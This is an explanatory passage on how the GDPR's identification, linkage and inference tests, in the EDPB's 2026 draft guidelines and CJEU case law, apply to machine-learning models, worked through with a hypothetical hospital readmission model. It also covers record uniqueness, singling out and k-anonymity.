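# Identification, Inference and Linkage Risks in Machine Learning under European Data Protection Law

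## The three risks and the two rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers only personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It does not cover anonymous data, from which nobody can identify anyone by means they are reasonably likely to use. The distinction is harder to apply to a machine-learning model than to a list of names and addresses, because a model is essentially a file of numbers. No patient or customer appears in it by name, but some of the numbers may depend on a single person's data closely enough to reveal something about them.

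European regulators ask whether someone can pick out one person's data (identification), join records that concern the same person (linkage), or deduce a fact about a person that the data does not state (inference). They first framed these three questions for datasets, so applying them to a model takes some adaptation, starting with an explanation of how a model comes to contain information about people.

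### Training and memorisation

A hypothetical hospital in a city of 400,000 people holds records on 10,000 patients, each with sex, year of birth, postcode area and diagnoses. It also knows which patients were readmitted after discharge. The hospital wants a model that predicts readmission, and it plans to offer the model to other hospitals.

The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A very simple model might have one parameter per attribute, such as the amount heart failure adds to the risk score, or the amount each decade of age adds. A neural network has far more parameters, arranged in layers, and usually nobody can say what any single one represents.

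Training sets their values. The training program runs a patient's record through the formula, gets a predicted probability of readmission and compares it with what happened. A loss function turns the error into a number, close to zero for a good prediction and large for a confident mistake. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and it repeats this over the whole dataset many times. With θ for the parameters, xᵢ for the attributes of patient i and yᵢ for that patient's outcome, it is looking for the θ that makes the average loss small:

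L(θ) = (1/10,000) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this supervised learning in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They separate the training stage from the deployment stage, when the trained model makes predictions about new cases. By then the hospital could have deleted its records, and only the parameters derived from them would remain.

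The training procedure does not distinguish between learning that heart failure patients often return and learning that one particular patient did, because both reduce the loss. With a common diagnosis, hundreds of patients push the parameters in much the same direction, and no single patient has much effect. Few other patients resemble one with a very rare disease, and a model with enough parameters can reduce its loss on that patient by fitting that one record. This is memorisation, the retention of particular training examples rather than general patterns.

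The research that Vassilev and colleagues review suggests that even careful training can produce memorisation. Neural networks can memorise even randomly selected datasets. Feldman showed that a model must memorise some training labels to get close to the lowest achievable error on new cases, and Brown and colleagues constructed two learning tasks in which high accuracy requires memorisation. Feldman's result is theoretical and Brown's tasks were made for the purpose, so neither shows how much the hospital's own model has memorised, which someone has to measure on the model itself.

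### Identification, linkage and inference

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the body in which the EU's data protection authorities agree common guidance. Its current guidance on anonymity, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), gives an everyday example of identification. A camera films a street where many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both. "The person in a black suit walking a dog" therefore picks out one individual without using a name. A guard watching the screen could stop that person and let everyone else pass.

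*EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (PPC Land, 2026) describes another of the guidelines' examples, this one about linkage. A board game shop removes names and contact details from its purchase records, but some of its customers also log the games they own on a public website. Anyone who can match a set of purchases to a collection on the website can link the two records and connect the shop's data to whatever the website shows about the collector.

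Inference can be simple arithmetic. A company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that it has six engineers and that the five in the product team earn €480,000 of that total. The sixth engineer therefore earns €70,000, a figure that appears in neither document.

In practice the risks overlap. The EDPB accepts that linkage is a form of inference, and one of its examples involves both. A research institute reduces patient records to counts of diagnoses, grouped by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. A neighbour who knows those three facts about someone, and knows that the counts include that person's record, may still be able to work out the diagnosis.

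That last piece of knowledge matters because a model can supply it. Membership inference means deducing whether a given person's data was used to train a model. The EDPB classes it as a form of inference and gives the example of a dataset about a rowing club, where anyone who works out that Alex is in the data learns that Alex is a member. At the invented hospital, working out that Alex is in the training data reveals that Alex was a patient there. If all the patients live in the city, only one resident in forty was a patient, so an outsider would learn a good deal from a confident answer.

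### From the 2014 opinion to the 2026 draft

The three questions come from the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques*, published in 2014, before the GDPR. The Working Party was the advisory body of data protection authorities under the previous EU directive, and the EDPB replaced it when the GDPR came into effect. On 7 July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft update of the opinion that keeps the three questions under new names.

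| Risk | Opinion of 2014 | Draft of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | *Singling out*: isolating some or all of the records that identify an individual | *No Record Isolation*: the data contains no unique combination of attribute values relating to a single individual |
| Linkage | *Linkability*: linking at least two records about the same person or group, in one database or across two | *No Linkage*: no record matches, with certainty or high likelihood, a record about the same person in a different dataset |
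| Inference | *Inference*: deducing the value of an attribute from other attributes with significant probability | *No Inference*: nobody can draw an inference from the data that is both specific and meaningful |

No Record Isolation differs somewhat from the old singling-out criterion, although the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* treats it as the same criterion renamed. The EDPB now keeps "singling out" for the further step from an isolated record to an individual. PPC Land recounts the example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions, where nearly every set of answers is unique but nothing connects a set to a person. Such a survey fails No Record Isolation but may still be anonymous.

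On paper, the EDPB defines linkage more narrowly than the Working Party did. Two law firm summaries, Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) and William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, describe it as a match with a different dataset, whereas the Working Party also counted matches within a single dataset. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because the EDPB defines a record as all the values known to relate to one individual, even if they sit in several rows of a table. An assessor has therefore already joined those rows before asking about linkage.

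Of the three risks, inference has changed the most. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party wrote that effective anonymisation prevents all parties from "inferring any information" in the dataset. Taken literally, that standard would rule out almost every useful statistic. The EDPB gives the example of the statement "Green is a popular colour", from which someone might infer that Connor likes green, even though the statement is not about him. Under the draft, an inference therefore counts against a dataset only if it is both specific and meaningful. A specific inference relates to a single identified or identifiable individual. A meaningful inference is liable to affect that person's rights and interests, and it relies on the data under test, so that nobody could have drawn it from general knowledge or from information about the population at large.

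Data that passes all three criteria counts as anonymous. Data that fails one needs further analysis but is not automatically personal, as William Fry point out. The EDPB invited comments on this consultation version from 8 July to 30 October 2026, so the wording may still change.

In both documents, "identification" can mean either the narrow risk of picking out one person's data or the whole legal test. The Article 29 Working Party used it in the broad sense, to include potential identifiability through singling out, linkability and inference. The EDPB likewise defines identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently, and an attacker might do this by any of those three means. An assessment that reports "no identification risk" could therefore mean that the model passed one of three tests, or that it is legally anonymous.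 Using "identification" only for the narrow risk and "identifiability" for the legal question helps avoid this confusion.

Security researchers divide up the same ground by what the attacker is after. The privacy attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues include:

- data reconstruction, which recovers the content of training records, and its close relative training data extraction, which gets a generative model to output them;
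- membership inference;
- attribute inference, which deduces a sensitive characteristic of someone whose other characteristics the attacker partly knows;
- property inference, which uncovers a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of patients with a certain condition;
- model extraction, which copies the model itself.

This list of attacks only partly matches the regulators' three risks. Linkage is not listed as a separate attack, presumably because it depends as much on which outside records exist as on the model. A security report full of membership and reconstruction tests may therefore not cover linkage at all. Property inference and model extraction do not clearly fit any of the three risks, since the first reveals information about a group and the second reveals the model owner's secrets. Model extraction can still matter to patients, because an attacker with a copy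 of the model can then attempt attacks that require knowledge of its parameters.

### People in the training data and everyone else

The phrase "the model reveals things about people" can refer to two different worries. Suppose someone sends the hospital's model a series of queries and works out from its outputs that Alex was treated there, or for what condition. That is a leak about a person in the training data. Now suppose a doctor at another hospital enters the details of Maria, who was never a patient at the first hospital, and the model returns a high risk of readmission. The doctor has learned something about Maria, possibly something important, but it did not leak from the training data, because she was not in it.

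The EDPB illustrates this distinction with the example of a bank. An anonymised dataset of past loans shows that people with a certain combination of attributes often fail to repay. The bank applies the pattern to a new applicant and infers a high risk of default. That inference is personal data about the applicant, but it is not "meaningful" in the draft's sense, and the loan dataset can still satisfy No Inference.

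The source of the inference matters, and a person's presence in the training data does not establish it. Alex is in the data, but the model might predict Alex's readmission purely from what it learned about other patients of the same age with the same illness. According to the EDPB, an assessor should ideally trace how the inference arises. Where the processing is too opaque for that, as it will be with most neural networks, the assessor can train one model on the original dataset, D, and another on D′, the same dataset without Alex's record. If the inference about Alex works equally well with both models, it must come from the population at large rather than from Alex's record. If it works only with the model trained on D, that model carries information about Alex.

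Even attentive readers can confuse the two cases. PPC Land reported that a dataset can fail the inference test because of a conclusion about someone "never included in the original file". The comparison of D and D′ suggests otherwise, because the two datasets are identical when the person has no record to remove.

The distinction determines which legal question an assessor has to ask. A leak about Alex bears on whether the model itself still counts as personal data. The prediction about Maria does not raise that question, but the hospital processes her personal data when it enters her details and acts on the result, so the GDPR applies to that use. Passing every leak test therefore does not guarantee protection for the people on whom the model is used. In 2014, the Article 29 Working Party similarly warned against ignoring the effect that properly anonymised data can have on individuals,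 especially through profiling.

### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

Both rules bind the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, requires the controller to collect data for stated purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs. Minimisation therefore depends on the purpose, since a controller cannot judge whether a model needs postcodes without knowing what the model is for.

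The two rules apply to training data as to any other personal data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a consultation draft, cover private organisations that collect training data from websites. These organisations must comply with purpose limitation and should take measures to collect only the information their purpose requires. For example, they might set precise collection criteria or consider synthetic data before collecting real data.

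The hospital does not scrape data, but it has the same decisions to make. It may not need the exact year of birth to predict readmission if a ten-year age band works as well, and the postcode area may add little once the model has the diagnoses. Some time after the model has gone into use, an insurer asks to use it too. The insurer would get the same parameters as the other hospitals, and any leak test would give the same results if the access were the same. But the insurer would use the model for a different purpose, with different consequences for the people being scored.

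The hospital has to decide on its purpose and choose its data before training starts, because it cannot simply delete a column from a finished model. But the two rules are easier to understand after the three risks. Whether coarser ages or missing postcodes protect anyone depends on how much an attacker can do with exact ages and postcodes, and only the tests for identification, linkage and inference can show that.

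## Deciding whether a trained model counts as personal data

Before applying either rule to its model, the hospital has to decide whether the model is personal data. If the model is anonymous, the hospital can send copies to other hospitals without transferring anyone's personal data. If it is personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis for sharing it, and patients may have rights over it. Either way, the GDPR covers training on real patient records and, as with Maria, any later use of the model on a patient.

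### Relating to a person, and identifying one

Under the legal test in the EDPB's 2026 draft, information is personal data if it relates to a natural person and that person is identified or identifiable. If either condition is not met, the information is anonymous.

Information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its effect, and any one of these is enough. A patient record relates to the patient by its content. The value of a house is primarily a fact about the house, but it relates to the owner by its purpose when a tax office uses it to set the owner's taxes. Location data that a taxi firm collects only to plan better routes still relates to the drivers by its effect if it shows when they take their breaks. If a known technique can recover facts about one person from a set of totals, the totals may also relate to that person. A model's parameters are somewhat like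 such totals, since data from 10,000 patients shaped them together.

The second question depends on the meaning of "means reasonably likely to be used", a phrase from Recital 26 of the GDPR. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has mostly defined this phrase by what it excludes. A means may be excluded if using it would be impossible in practice, would take disproportionate time, money and labour, or would break the law, so that the likelihood of identification is in reality insignificant, though not necessarily zero. Assessors judge this likelihood using objective factors: how unique and precise the data is, who has access to it, what additional information exists and what it would cost to get, and what technology can do now or in the foreseeable future.

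That additional information may be held by someone else and be available to the data holder only indirectly. In *Breyer*, a 2016 CJEU case, German federal websites stored visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that devices use on the internet, to fend off attacks and help prosecute attackers. The website operators could not tell who was behind an address, but the visitor's internet provider could. *Identifiability, as a Data Risk* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) recounts that the Court relied on the fact that an operator could go to the authorities, who could then get the name from the provider.

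Stalla-Bourdillon explains the result using two properties of data. Data is distinguishing if it sets a person apart from others, and available if someone relevant can combine it with information that shows who the person is. In the hospital's case, a memorised combination of age, postcode and diagnoses might be distinguishing, and it would be available to anyone who knows enough about the patient to recognise it.

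The EDPB reads "means" broadly. A re-identification technique counts as one of a company's own means even if the company lacks the skill to use it, so long as it could easily hire someone who has that skill. The EDPB also cautions against arguing that a recipient has no motive, because motives are hard to demonstrate and can change, and a lack of motive does not prevent accidents. A legal prohibition counts as a barrier, on the general assumption that people follow the law, but evidence of weak enforcement or past breaches can rebut that assumption. A contractual promise not to re-identify anyone has less weight and can only complement technical measures, since the parties may revise or ignore it.

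How much less weight is open to argument. In May 2026 the EDPB commented on a European Commission plan to make Alphabet, Google's parent company, share search data with rival search engines. Rijo (2026) reported in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the EDPB had accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for click data that it called highly unique. Talus (2026), the EDPB's chair, warned in the letter to the Commission that the comments were "highly contextual" and that the measures might not achieve anonymisation in other cases, so the hospital would be unwise to treat the Google case as a precedent.

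Before the 2026 draft, Stalla-Bourdillon pointed out that the CJEU had focused on the expected uses of data and had not expressly stressed unintended recipients. The EDPB now stresses them, and lists rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and cybercriminals among those whose capabilities may matter, though an assessor need not consider all of them in every case.

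### Why the answer depends on who holds the data

The same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, because the two may have different means of identifying people. The main authority on this is the CJEU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a dispute over comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank.

*The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) describes a dispute over whether coded comments were personal data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people in a procedure about possible compensation. Each comment got a random 33-digit code, and only the SRB could use the codes to look up who had written what. The SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the advisory firm Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European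 Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but the SRB replied that the comments it had sent to Deloitte were not personal data.

The CJEU summarised its ruling of 4 September 2025 in a press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025). A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so the EDPS did not have to analyse the comments further to establish that link. Pseudonymised data, with codes in place of names, is not always personal data for everyone, because the codes may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when the controller collects it, so for that duty identifiability is assessed from the controller's perspective. The SRB therefore had this duty whether or not Deloitte, the recipient, could identify any of the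 commenters.

The case arose under Regulation 2018/1725, the data protection law for EU institutions, but the Court regards that law's definition of personal data as essentially identical to the GDPR's. Chiara derives four conditions from the judgment under which coded data is not personal for a recipient. The sender's safeguards must prevent anyone from attributing the data to a person. The recipient must be unable to remove those safeguards, must have no other way of identifying people, and must not pass the data to anyone who can identify them.

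The last condition reflects *Scania*, a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers. Such a number may not in itself be personal data for the manufacturer. But if an independent repairer can link it to an owner, it is personal data for the repairer and, indirectly, for the manufacturer that supplies it. A controller that cannot identify people from its data therefore still cannot call the data anonymous if it gives the data to someone who can.

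A contractor cannot rely on its own inability to identify people either. In one of the EDPB's examples, a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on its behalf. The retailer can identify the customers, so the data is personal for both the retailer and the agency. In another, a hospital sends an independent research institute patient records that do not by themselves identify anyone. The institute decides for itself what to do with the records, so whether they are personal data in its hands depends on its own perspective.

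### The two-part test for models

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies the test to AI models trained on personal data. The Irish data protection authority had asked whether a finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data, and the EDPB answered that it does not always do so. Models designed to provide information about people in the training data, such as a voice model that imitates one individual, cannot be anonymous. Other models may still have personal data "absorbed" in their parameters, and whether they are anonymous depends on the case.

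For such a model to be anonymous, two likelihoods must both be insignificant for every person in the training data:

- the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
- the likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Anyone who has a model's parameter file can try to extract personal data from it directly, while anyone who can send the model inputs can try to obtain the data through queries. A filter that blocks revealing outputs may help against queries, but it gives no protection once someone has the file, and the EDPB wants assessors to consider direct access as well. The EDPB also accepts that a model open only to employees may need less testing than a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack with an unknown range of methods. Passing a test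 is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the test covered.

The EDPB words the condition about queries in two ways. In one paragraph, no output may relate to the people whose data trained the model. Taken literally, that might rule out a readmission score for Alex that the model would have produced even without Alex's record. The concluding formulation concerns whether queries can yield the personal data of people in the training set. This is probably the better reading, because it fits the 2026 draft's comparison between results obtained with and without one person's record.

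In 2024 the EDPB told authorities to use the three criteria from the 2014 opinion for models too, but noted that models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate or link directly. Whether a model counts as personal data therefore depends largely on the inference criterion. The EDPB confirmed this in the 2026 draft, under which an inference about someone, drawn by querying or prompting a model, violates No Inference if it is both specific and meaningful.

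### The dispute over language models

Veale, Binns and Edwards considered whether a model can itself be personal data before the EDPB issued its opinion. Their paper, *Algorithms that remember* (2018), covers data protection law and model inversion, a type of attack that reconstructs features of the training data. The EDPB cites the paper among the research on extraction.

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, argued the other side in detail in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). Its argument starts with how a language model handles text. The model splits text into short fragments called tokens, so that "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts numbers that represent how the fragments relate to each other, for example how often "ller" follows "Mü". None of the fragments carries any information about Mia Müller, and the same fragments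 appear in other words.

The authority contrasted these fragments with items the CJEU had considered in earlier cases, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which points to a particular person or to something connected with one. In its view, the contents of a language model fail the first legal test because they do not relate to anyone, so there is no need to consider the means of identification. Storing a language model is therefore not processing of personal data, and people cannot demand access to the model or erasure from it, although they can still make such claims about a system's inputs and outputs.

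Hamburg's authority also argued that a model may not count as personal data even if it reproduces training data under attack. A plausible output may match the training data by coincidence, and telling a real match from an invented one requires access to that data, which developers seldom publish in full. Designing the attack also takes expertise and time. The authority thought that this effort could well be disproportionate, and that overcoming a developer's safeguards might be illegal in Germany. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

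The argument from tokens is the weaker of the two. A computer also stores an ordinary letter as a series of numbers, none of which alone contains information about the people named in the letter. The test is whether someone can get the information back out. Hamburg replies that a model, unlike an encrypted file, has no key that restores all of its training data. That is true, but someone who recovers one patient's record has obtained personal data even without the other 9,999 records. The EDPB likewise holds that information can relate to a person even if its technical encoding hides the link.

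The argument from effort is better, because effort is part of the legal test. An example in the EDPB's 2026 draft gives it some support. Someone tries to infer the salaries of all the employees in a big organisation, succeeds for only one of them, and can only guess which one. The EDPB does not count this as effective identification. An attacker who cannot tell a memorised record from an invented one is in a similar position. But whether attackers can tell the two apart varies by model, so the argument is a poor basis for a rule about all language models. The EDPB also expects time and cost to matter less as AI agents make re-identification techniques cheaper to run.

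Other German authorities have taken a different position from Hamburg's. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that the state's authority said in October 2024 that numerically coded data may identify a person, so a provider has to assess whether third parties could receive personal data as output. The federal authority, BfDI (2025), wrote that models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) argued that whether a model counts as personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. The CJEU took a similar approach to coded data a year later.

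When Hamburg published its paper, the CJEU had not ruled on whether language models store personal data. *EDPS v SRB* did not settle this, because it was about coded comments and most of what it added concerns identifiability, a question Hamburg thought would not need to be answered.

The hospital could not rely on the argument from tokens anyway, because its model takes in patient attributes such as age and diagnosis and does not split text into fragments. The Danish comparison with a statistical report fits the hospital's model better, but the example of the engineers' salaries showed that even totals can reveal a fact about one person.

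### The order of steps in the 2026 draft

The EDPB's draft guidelines turn the legal test into a procedure, which an assessor could follow for a model in this order:

1. Decide whose perspective counts, by asking for whom the data is supposed to be anonymous.
2. Map the data and any outside information that could help to identify people. If the data is obviously personal, stop here.
3. Choose the simplified or the contextual approach.
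4. Apply the three criteria.
5. If the data fails a criterion, work out whether the failure makes anyone identifiable.

Under the simplified approach, the assessor ignores differences between the parties and assumes that useful information is available if anyone could obtain it. This is cautious, but it can lead the assessor to treat anonymous data as personal. Under the contextual approach, the assessor considers what each relevant party knows, can access and can afford. This fully reflects the legal standard, but an assessor who overlooks someone's capabilities may wrongly declare the data anonymous, so the EDPB recommends a safety margin.

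An assessor can also use the two approaches in sequence, starting with the simplified one. If no re-identification technique works even in theory, the data is anonymous. If one does, the assessor moves to the contextual approach and asks whether any relevant party is reasonably likely to use it. Passing the simplified approach is therefore good evidence of anonymity. Failing it proves little, and the EDPB adds that third parties cannot use this approach to prove definitively that a controller's data is personal.

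The EDPB applies the contextual approach to the research institute from its earlier example, which this time holds a table of individual patients. The institute has deleted the original records and has strong security, but it assumes that the table may still leak. It lists those who might then see it: its own staff, accidental recipients, hackers, public authorities, and anyone who gets a copy from them. To connect a row with a patient, these people would need to know what the neighbour knew in the earlier example, including that the patient is in the data. Close friends and relatives may know all that, but the institute considers a leaked copy extremely unlikely to reach them. It concludes that nobody who is likely to have the table would also know that a given patient is in it. The EDPB stresses that such reasoning depends on the specific case. It might fail, for example, for a hospital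 whose staff and patients live in the same city.

Passing all three criteria ends the assessment under either approach. If a criterion is failed, the assessor essentially asks whether the failure enables singling out or identification in practice, according to William Fry's summary. Suppose a record links to a second dataset. If that dataset contains a name or other identifying attributes, the original data is personal. If not, the assessor applies the three criteria again to the combined information, which counts as anonymous if it passes.

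A dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for everyone in it. A controller who finds one identifiable person in a table can separate that person's rows from the rest. Separating one person's data from a neural network is much harder, because everyone in the training data influenced the same parameters. A successful attack on one person will therefore usually mean that the whole model counts as personal data.

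The procedure is more permissive than many people's reading of the 2014 opinion, which El Emam and Álvarez critically appraised in 2015. According to Stalla-Bourdillon, a fair number of consultants and practitioners had concluded that a controller could anonymise data only by aggregating it and destroying the individual records. The EDPB now accepts that anonymisation can succeed even if the controller keeps the original data. It also accepts that individual records can be anonymous without aggregation, but expects re-identification to work best on records with many detailed attributes, the kind hospitals tend to hold.

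The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation do not appear to be final yet. The consultation on them closed less than two weeks before 11 November, and the EDPB's announcements on 11 and 13 November concerned data transfers within corporate groups and contractual clauses. The Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of EU reforms, could change the definition of personal data. Controllers who assessed a dataset under the 2014 opinion do not have to start again, but the EDPB recommends reassessing from time to time.

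### The hospital, a partner and the public

Suppose a test reveals that the hospital's model has memorised part of the record of one patient with a very rare disease. If the model had memorised nothing about any patient, it would contain only general patterns, and it would not matter who held it.

The hospital can match the trace to the patient immediately because it has the patient's file, so for the hospital the model is personal data. Deleting the training dataset would change little, since the hospital can hardly delete the files it uses to treat people, and the staff who treated the patient might recognise the case anyway.

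A partner hospital uses the model remotely. It submits its own patients' details and receives risk scores, but never receives the parameters. It decides for itself how to use the scores, so its own perspective determines whether the model is personal data for it. If it were running the model on the first hospital's behalf, the first hospital's perspective would apply and the model would be personal data for both.

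The partner can get at the trace only through queries, and its chances of success depend on how detailed the scores are, how many queries it can send and what its staff already know. If the two hospitals serve the same region, a doctor at the partner may have seen the patient with the rare disease and could enter the right age, postcode and diagnoses. In that respect the partner is more dangerous than a stranger. The first hospital could round the scores, limit the number of queries and add a contract that forbids attempts at identification. If tests then show that queries reveal nothing about the patient, the model may be anonymous for the partner while it remains personal data for the first hospital. The assessment would also have to cover the chance that the partner obtains the parameters, through a leak or by sending enough queries to build a copy.

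If the hospital later decided to send the partner the file itself, it probably could not omit the partner from what it tells patients about recipients merely because the partner cannot identify anyone. Under the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*, the duty to inform them depends on the hospital's perspective when it collected the data.

If the hospital publishes the parameters, it has to consider everyone who might download them. In *OC v Commission* (2024), a press release was intended for journalists, so the CJEU assessed it from the perspective of investigative journalists, whose research skills exceed those of an average person. A public model would reach both people who know how to analyse parameters and people who know the patient. Even if neither group could identify the patient alone, the EDPB also counts means that several people could combine. Limits on queries would no longer help, since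 anyone could run the model on their own computer. The contextual approach would then lead to much the same result as the simplified one, because somebody is likely to have each piece of the necessary information.

If the published model still contained the trace, it would be personal data for anyone reasonably likely to recover the trace and identify the patient. By the logic of *Scania*, it would also be personal data for the hospital that published it, even if the hospital could no longer identify the patient itself. To publish the model as anonymous, the hospital would have to show that the likelihood of identification with present or foreseeable techniques is insignificant for each of its 10,000 patients. If a better attack appeared a few years later, the model could become personal data again, and the hospital would have no practical way to recall the copies.

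## Testing for identification

The hospital example assumed that someone could pick out a patient with a rare disease. To test whether this is possible, an assessor examines the training data and then the model. The data comes first because it is easier to examine and shows which patients have few others like them. A model is more likely to memorise those patients' records.

### Counting unique records

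An assessor can generally test No Record Isolation, the EDPB's criterion for this risk, using only the dataset. At the hospital, the assessor counts how many patients share each combination of attribute values. If any combination belongs to only one patient, that record is unique and the data fails the test.

Common values can form a rare combination. Freshfields' *Anonymous or not?* (2026) gives the example of an office where several people work in finance and several leave after 8 p.m., but perhaps only one does both.

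Leaving diagnoses aside for now, the hospital has 2 sexes, 80 birth years and 50 postcode areas, which make 2 × 80 × 50 = 8,000 possible combinations. If patients fell evenly across them, any other patient would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of sharing Alex's combination. The chance that none of the other 9,999 patients shares it is

(1 − 1/8,000)^9,999 ≈ e^(−1.25) ≈ 0.2865

so about 2,865 of the 10,000 patients would be unique on these three attributes alone.

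Real patients are not spread evenly across the combinations, because hospitals treat more old people than young ones and some postcode areas have more residents than others. Suppose 8,000 of the patients share the 1,600 most common combinations, and the other 2,000 are spread across the remaining 6,400.

| Patients | Combinations | Patients per combination | Expected unique patients |
|---|---|---|---|
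| All 10,000, evenly | 8,000 | 1.25 | 2,865 |
| 8,000 in common combinations | 1,600 | 5 | 54 |
| 2,000 in rare combinations | 6,400 | 0.31 | 1,463 |

The total falls by almost half, to 1,517, but the risk is now concentrated in the rare group, where a patient has a 73% chance of being unique, against less than 1% in the common group. An average is therefore a poor guide when a dataset has to be safe for everyone in it. An uneven spread can also raise the total, though never above about 2,943 with 8,000 combinations.

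One way to find the exposed patients is to look for outliers. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* describes software with an outlier check that flags participants in brain-scan studies who may need attention. The software includes this check because existing risk scores have no absolute threshold for an individual. The creators of one score recommend a cut-off of 0.04 but admit that it is arbitrary. An outlier check would help the hospital decide which patients to examine first, but it could not rule out risk for the rest.

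Adding diagnoses makes many more patients unique. If each patient also had one of 20 equally common main diagnoses, there would be 160,000 combinations and about 9,394 unique patients. Coarser ages or postcodes would reduce this number, but detailed medical records will nearly always fail this criterion. According to PPC Land, the EDPB's example is a table of five patients with sex, date of birth, postcode and an autoimmune diagnosis, in which all five are unique.

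### From a unique record to a person

To identify someone from a unique record, an attacker also needs some way to connect the record to that person, although this need not be a name.

If the city's 400,000 residents were spread evenly across the 8,000 combinations, each combination would have 50 people. If only one patient in the data is a woman born in 1948 from a certain postcode area, an outsider still cannot tell which of about 50 women she is. A neighbour who knows that one of those women was a patient can tell that the row is hers and read her diagnoses.

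In *Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability*, Cohen, Jacob and colleagues (2026) simulated a re-identification attack on the records of 1,938,898 patients of the public hospitals in and around Paris. The attacker already knew a target's sex, date of birth, dates of admission and discharge, hospitals visited and, where relevant, date of death. With access to the whole unprotected dataset, the attacker could re-identify 94% of patients' records.

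They also gave the attacker smaller groups of patients and shifted the dates to make patients harder to identify. Across all these settings, the median success rate was 0.9% if the attacker did not know whether the target was in the group, and 99% if the attacker did. The first figure is low largely because the target may not be in the group. Even the smallest group had 3,580 patients, and a randomly chosen patient had less than a 0.2% chance of being in it. That small chance gave the patients in the group little protection from an attacker who knew they were there.

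The hospital should not rely too heavily on the 50 candidates either, because its postcode areas are large, with 8,000 residents each. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Aloni Cohen, 2022) cites a finding that 44% of the US population in the 2010 census was unique on age, sex and census block, a much smaller area. If such a person's record is unique in the data, it may also be unique in the population, in which case an attacker does not need to know who was a patient.

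The legal commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* welcomes the EDPB's distinction between unique records and identified people as "a major victory for common sense". The Article 29 Working Party seems to have been stricter in 2014. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) points out that the Working Party's opinion cited a dataset in which four times and places were enough to isolate 95% of people. The Working Party treated this as singling out, although nobody had shown how to connect the location traces to names. Under the 2026 draft, an assessor would also have to ask who could make that connection.

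### A test that allows for luck

Counting unique rows works for a table of patients but not for a set of totals or a model, because neither has rows. Cohen and Nissim's test, predicate singling out, applies to any kind of release. An attacker sees what the hospital publishes and writes a description, such as "woman, born in 1948, with heart failure". The attacker isolates a patient if the description matches exactly one person in the original data.

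Sometimes this happens by luck. In Cohen and Nissim's example, a dataset contains 365 people chosen at random, and an attacker who has seen none of it writes "born on 15 March". If birthdays fall evenly over the year, exactly one person in the dataset matches with a probability of

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%

In a dataset of any reasonable size, an attacker can have up to about a 37% chance of isolating someone by luck, without looking at the release. If n is the number of people and w is the probability that the attacker's description fits a random person, the chance that it fits exactly one person is n·w·(1 − w)^(n−1). This is highest, at about 37%, when w is 1/n. No safeguard can therefore reduce an attacker's chance of success below that level.

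An attack therefore has to do better than luck, and this is much easier to detect when the descriptions are very specific. Among the hospital's 10,000 patients, a description that fits one person in a million would isolate somebody by luck only about 1% of the time. An attacker who succeeded 10% of the time with such descriptions must have learned something from the release. A release method passes the test if no attacker can do more than negligibly better than luck, whatever population the data comes from.

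Cohen and Nissim regard passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for anonymity. The test considers only randomly sampled records and an attacker with no outside knowledge, so it does not cover the neighbour in the earlier example. They also prove that safe releases can become unsafe in combination. One exact count, such as the number of patients with diabetes, passes, but a large enough collection of such counts can let an attacker isolate a patient almost every time. The same concern applies to a model that answers unlimited queries.

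### Why k-anonymity fails

The best-known defence against unique records is k-anonymity, which makes each record match at least k − 1 others. The hospital could reach k = 5 by replacing exact birth years with ranges and merging postcode areas until every patient's row matched at least four others. If it did this for every attribute, no row would be unique and the table would satisfy the wording of No Record Isolation. The Article 29 Working Party concluded in 2014 that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out.

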